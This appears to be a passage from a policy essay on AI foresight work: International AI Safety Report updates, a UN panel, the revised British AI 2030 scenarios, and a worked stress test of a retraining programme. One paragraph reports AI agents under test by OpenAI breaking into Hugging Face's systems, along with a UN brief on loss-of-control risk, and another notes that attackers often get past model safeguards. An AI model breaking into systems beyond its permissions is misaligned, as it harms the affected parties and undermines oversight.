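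Between the two editions, the team published two "Key Updates" because the field was moving too fast for a single annual report (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). Each update revised only part of the report. The first, on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and their risks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards and found that skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. It left society's ability to withstand and recover from harm to the next full edition.

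The updates also came late in the cycle. None appeared for more than eight months after the first edition in January 2025, so a minister who needed advice that September had nothing newer than that edition. Two updates and a new edition then appeared within a four-month period.

Even a new edition is soon out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By early May METR had found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a person 3.1 hours, with an 80% success rate. If "reliably" means roughly 80%, task length had grown sixfold in three months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold between yearly reports, but only 3.2-fold between half-yearly ones and 1.8-fold between quarterly ones.

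More frequent reports would probably get less scrutiny. Nearly 50 companies and civil society organisations reviewed the full edition of February 2026, whereas the November update credits three people for their comments, besides its standing advisers.

In that edition, Bengio and colleagues also dropped four subjects covered in the first (bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects) to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. This may have improved the analysis, but readers can no longer follow those subjects from one edition to the next. The team expects other bodies to cover such subjects, including a United Nations panel of 40 experts that must also report every year. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*.

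Less than three months later, the panel responded to a single incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the breach on 21 September. The panel released the brief unedited while world leaders were meeting in New York. The experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. A brief like this reaches ministers while they are paying attention, but a panel that relied on incidents to choose its subjects would neglect slow changes that cause no incident, such as the loss of writing skills.

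### Delays in publication

The Australian academies' review was published after a delay of 69 days. The British team finished its original research in September 2023, and the government published the scenarios on 28 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*. That delay of about 19 months was more than a fifth of the time between the end of the research and the end of 2030. At the pace METR measured for models released since 2023, the length of tasks that models can complete would have grown about 1.4-fold during the Australian delay and about 21-fold during the British one.

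The delay probably mattered less inside government. In its list of changes, the Government Office for Science refers to a "Jan. 2024 report", so officials apparently had a finished version about 15 months before the public did. But the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* was also meant to help industry and civil society test their plans. The rewritten scenarios replaced it in June 2026, less than 14 months after publication, a shorter period than the delay.

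### What changed in the British scenarios

In response to peer reviewers' comments, the 2026 team separated labour displacement from adoption. It also moved constraints such as shortages of computing power from the uncertainty about ownership and access to the uncertainty about capability, which they affect more directly. The scenarios changed more than the uncertainties did.

| First set | New set | Main changes listed |
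|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access raised from 1 to 2, adoption lowered from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability lowered from 3 to 1, more attention to benefits |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety lowered from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 (compared with Knife Edge) |
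| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario |

The team dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. Even if models improved more slowly, companies could find new ways to build products with them. The team also merged two scenarios about AI with unintended goals, which made room for Augmented Growth, a scenario it added to balance risks and opportunities.

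Some of these changes reflect events since 2023, but others correct the original work. For example, the team raised adoption in Transformation Economy because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it, which was equally true in 2023. A department that tested an employment policy on the old scenario planned for heavy job losses with only moderate adoption, and should probably repeat the test. The team gives reasons for each change, which makes such cases easy to find.

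Readers can't use the scores to measure how expectations have changed, though, because the extremes that define each scale have moved. The open-model scenario's capability score fell from 3 to 1, for example, but the AI in the new version may well be more capable than in the old one.

The list of changes also contains a mistake. It gives Slow Burn an access score of 2, but the narrative gives 3 and the chart shows about 3, so 3 is probably the intended score. The difference is small, but an official who used the list would think AI models were harder to obtain in this future than the narrative describes.

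The Government Office for Science gives no date for the next revision and no event that would trigger one. A sensible trigger would be AI doing something that the lowest capability level rules out for 2030. This autumn's mathematical proofs would already have triggered a revision under that rule.

### Working backwards and preparing for shocks

The first of three exercises the British team recommends is backcasting, which the Rathenau Instituut also used for Dutch science. Officials start with the future they want in 2030 and work back to the steps that would lead there. They then separate the steps Britain controls from those it can only influence, and look for steps that would help in several futures.

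Suppose ministers want every office worker who loses a job to AI in 2030 to be able to start a one-year retraining course. Colleges would have to recruit teachers during 2029, so the money would have to be in the autumn 2028 budget. To have results from a one-year pilot by then, the government would need to design it in the first half of 2027 and start it that September, so the first deadline is months away. Britain controls the funding and the courses, can influence whether employers hire the graduates, and has little influence over how fast American companies improve their models.

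Another exercise is about shocks, which the team divides into three types. A policy that officials expect to work may fail, a trend they expect to continue may stop, or something they don't expect may happen. For each shock, they ask whether it makes any scenario more likely, how it would change conditions in their sector, and what preparations would help.

For the retraining plan, the first type of shock might be that employers refuse to hire the graduates. The second might be that care homes, which have long needed more staff, start to use robots instead. The third might be that the United States cuts off British access to its best models, and firms that had dismissed their clerks want to rehire them. Officials should also consider good surprises, such as universal support for safety standards, which is one of the team's examples.

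### A stress test of a retraining programme

In a stress test, officials consider a proposed policy in each scenario and ask what would help or hinder it, how its success would vary, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. Suppose the retraining courses cost £10,000 per person, and the government counts a course as successful if the trainee has a job six months later. The percentages below are invented, except for the British team's statement that only half of displaced workers find new jobs in the last two scenarios.

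| Scenario | In work without the course | In work with the course | Cost per extra job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 85% | 90% | £200,000 |
| Open Frontier | 80% | 90% | £100,000 |
| Augmented Growth | 80% | 95% | £67,000 |
| Transformation Economy | 50% | 60% | £100,000 |
| Take-Off | 50% | 55% | £200,000 |

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI mainly replaces junior staff in large companies and in fields such as accountancy and customer service. A national retraining programme would have many empty places, so a small one for those occupations would be better. In the Open Frontier scenario, more people lose their jobs, but they generally find others at much lower pay. The government should therefore judge retraining courses by participants' wages as well as their employment.

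Augmented Growth is the easiest future for the programme. Firms are expanding, and there are many new jobs in supervising AI and fitting it into businesses. Demand for builders and hospitality staff is also growing. The main danger is paying for training that employers would have provided anyway.

In Transformation Economy, far more people need the courses, but jobs are scarce as well as skills. If care homes have a fixed number of vacancies, a trainee who gets one may displace another applicant, and the courses could add almost no extra jobs. Extra applicants could also push down wages for existing care workers. Income tax revenue falls, so the Treasury might cut the programme when people need it most. In Take-Off, the economy is booming, but robots can handle complex tasks in many industries, so even a construction course may not lead to a lasting career, and income support would matter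 more than training.

Each course adds twice as many jobs in Transformation Economy as in Slow Burn, even though the programme's success rate is lower (60% compared with 90%). The success rate alone would therefore mislead ministers. Officials should compare trainees with similar people who didn't take a course, and start collecting the data for this comparison in the pilot.

The test also suggests changes to the design. Contracts with colleges should let the government expand or shrink the programme quickly, because the number of displaced workers varies widely between scenarios. Courses for work that requires physical presence would be useful in at least two scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. A reserve fund would protect the programme if tax revenue fell, but the test can't show how large the fund should be, because that depends on how likely the worse scenarios are.

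### The health department's version

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) adapted the scenarios in three phases. First it assumed high AI capability, reasoning that the important question was how the health system would use and benefit from advanced AI. It then reinterpreted the other uncertainties. For example, global cooperation became partly a question of whether Britain builds or buys its AI. The published list of reinterpreted uncertainties omits labour displacement, though the department later examined effects on the workforce.

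In the second phase, DHSC chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and extended each further into the future. It examined all three for readiness, national control and competitiveness, then for effects on health services, social care, patients, staff and equity. Using the same headings made the scenarios easier to compare. Finally, the department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, analysed the anonymised transcripts for common themes, and refined the scenarios.

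It is reasonable to take advanced AI as given after the past year's progress. But the two scenarios DHSC left out, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, are also the only ones in which public attitudes deter some uses of AI in health care. The department therefore tested its plans mostly against futures in which patients accept the technology, although it could have added public resistance to one of the scenarios it kept.

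When DHSC left out the Open Frontier scenario, it also left out that scenario's frequent attacks with cheap open models, which hospitals may face whether or not AI progress slows. DHSC could have kept its assumption about capability and still included the scenario's security problems.

### Has any assessment changed a decision?

The Government Office for Science writes that departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. Thirteen government bodies took part in workshops for the new set. However, the office doesn't name any decision that either set changed. The DHSC case study describes a method but doesn't report any change to the department's plans, and Global Government Forum lists the recommended uses but gives no example of a changed policy. These sources provide good evidence that British officials use the scenarios, but no evidence that the scenarios changed their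 decisions.

The scenarios may still have had an effect. Advice to ministers is often confidential, and a successful stress test may confirm a policy or stop a bad idea before anyone announces it. But outsiders would see the same thing if a department held a workshop, circulated the notes and changed nothing.

Officials used the Australian review to support the government's consultation on AI regulation, but this doesn't show that any option in the discussion paper would have been different without the review. Australia now contributes to the international report. Liming Zhu of CSIRO's Data61 sat on its advisory panel, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). This gives the government advice that experts revise regularly, but Australia's participation doesn't show that the report has influenced Australian law.

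The influence of assessments on one another is much easier to trace. Bengio and colleagues drew on the OECD's scenarios and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and the British team cites that edition. Sharing work saves time, but it makes agreement between these reports weaker evidence that they are right.

Departments could provide better evidence of whether stress tests influence policy, with little effort. Before a test, officials would write down the policy they intend to recommend, and afterwards they would record what they changed and why. Departments could publish both notes after a year or two, to protect confidential advice. If the notes showed that officials rarely changed their recommendations, the government could spend the money for stress tests on something else.
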